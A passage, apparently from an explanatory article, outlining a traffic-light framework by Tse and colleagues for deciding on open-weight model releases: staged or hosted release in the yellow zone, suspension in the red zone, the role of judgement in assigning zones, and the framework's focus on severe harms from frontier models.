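| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer a hosted version while assessing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

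The yellow zone is the most useful to a developer because it offers options between publishing a model and keeping it secret. A company can let security researchers test a hosted version and see what people do with it before deciding whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But once the weights are public, the developer loses most of the benefits of having limited access earlier.

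Assigning a model to a zone also depends heavily on judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the factors together instead of setting a separate test for each, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. They acknowledge that current methods can make safeguards seem more durable than they are, and advise developers to treat estimates of remaining risk as especially uncertain. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework's only recommendation is for others, such as hosting platforms, to act.

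The framework targets severe harms, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and sets no separate limit for ordinary fraud. It also covers only models near the current frontier, so it would not have applied to the small Llama model that EvilTokens used.
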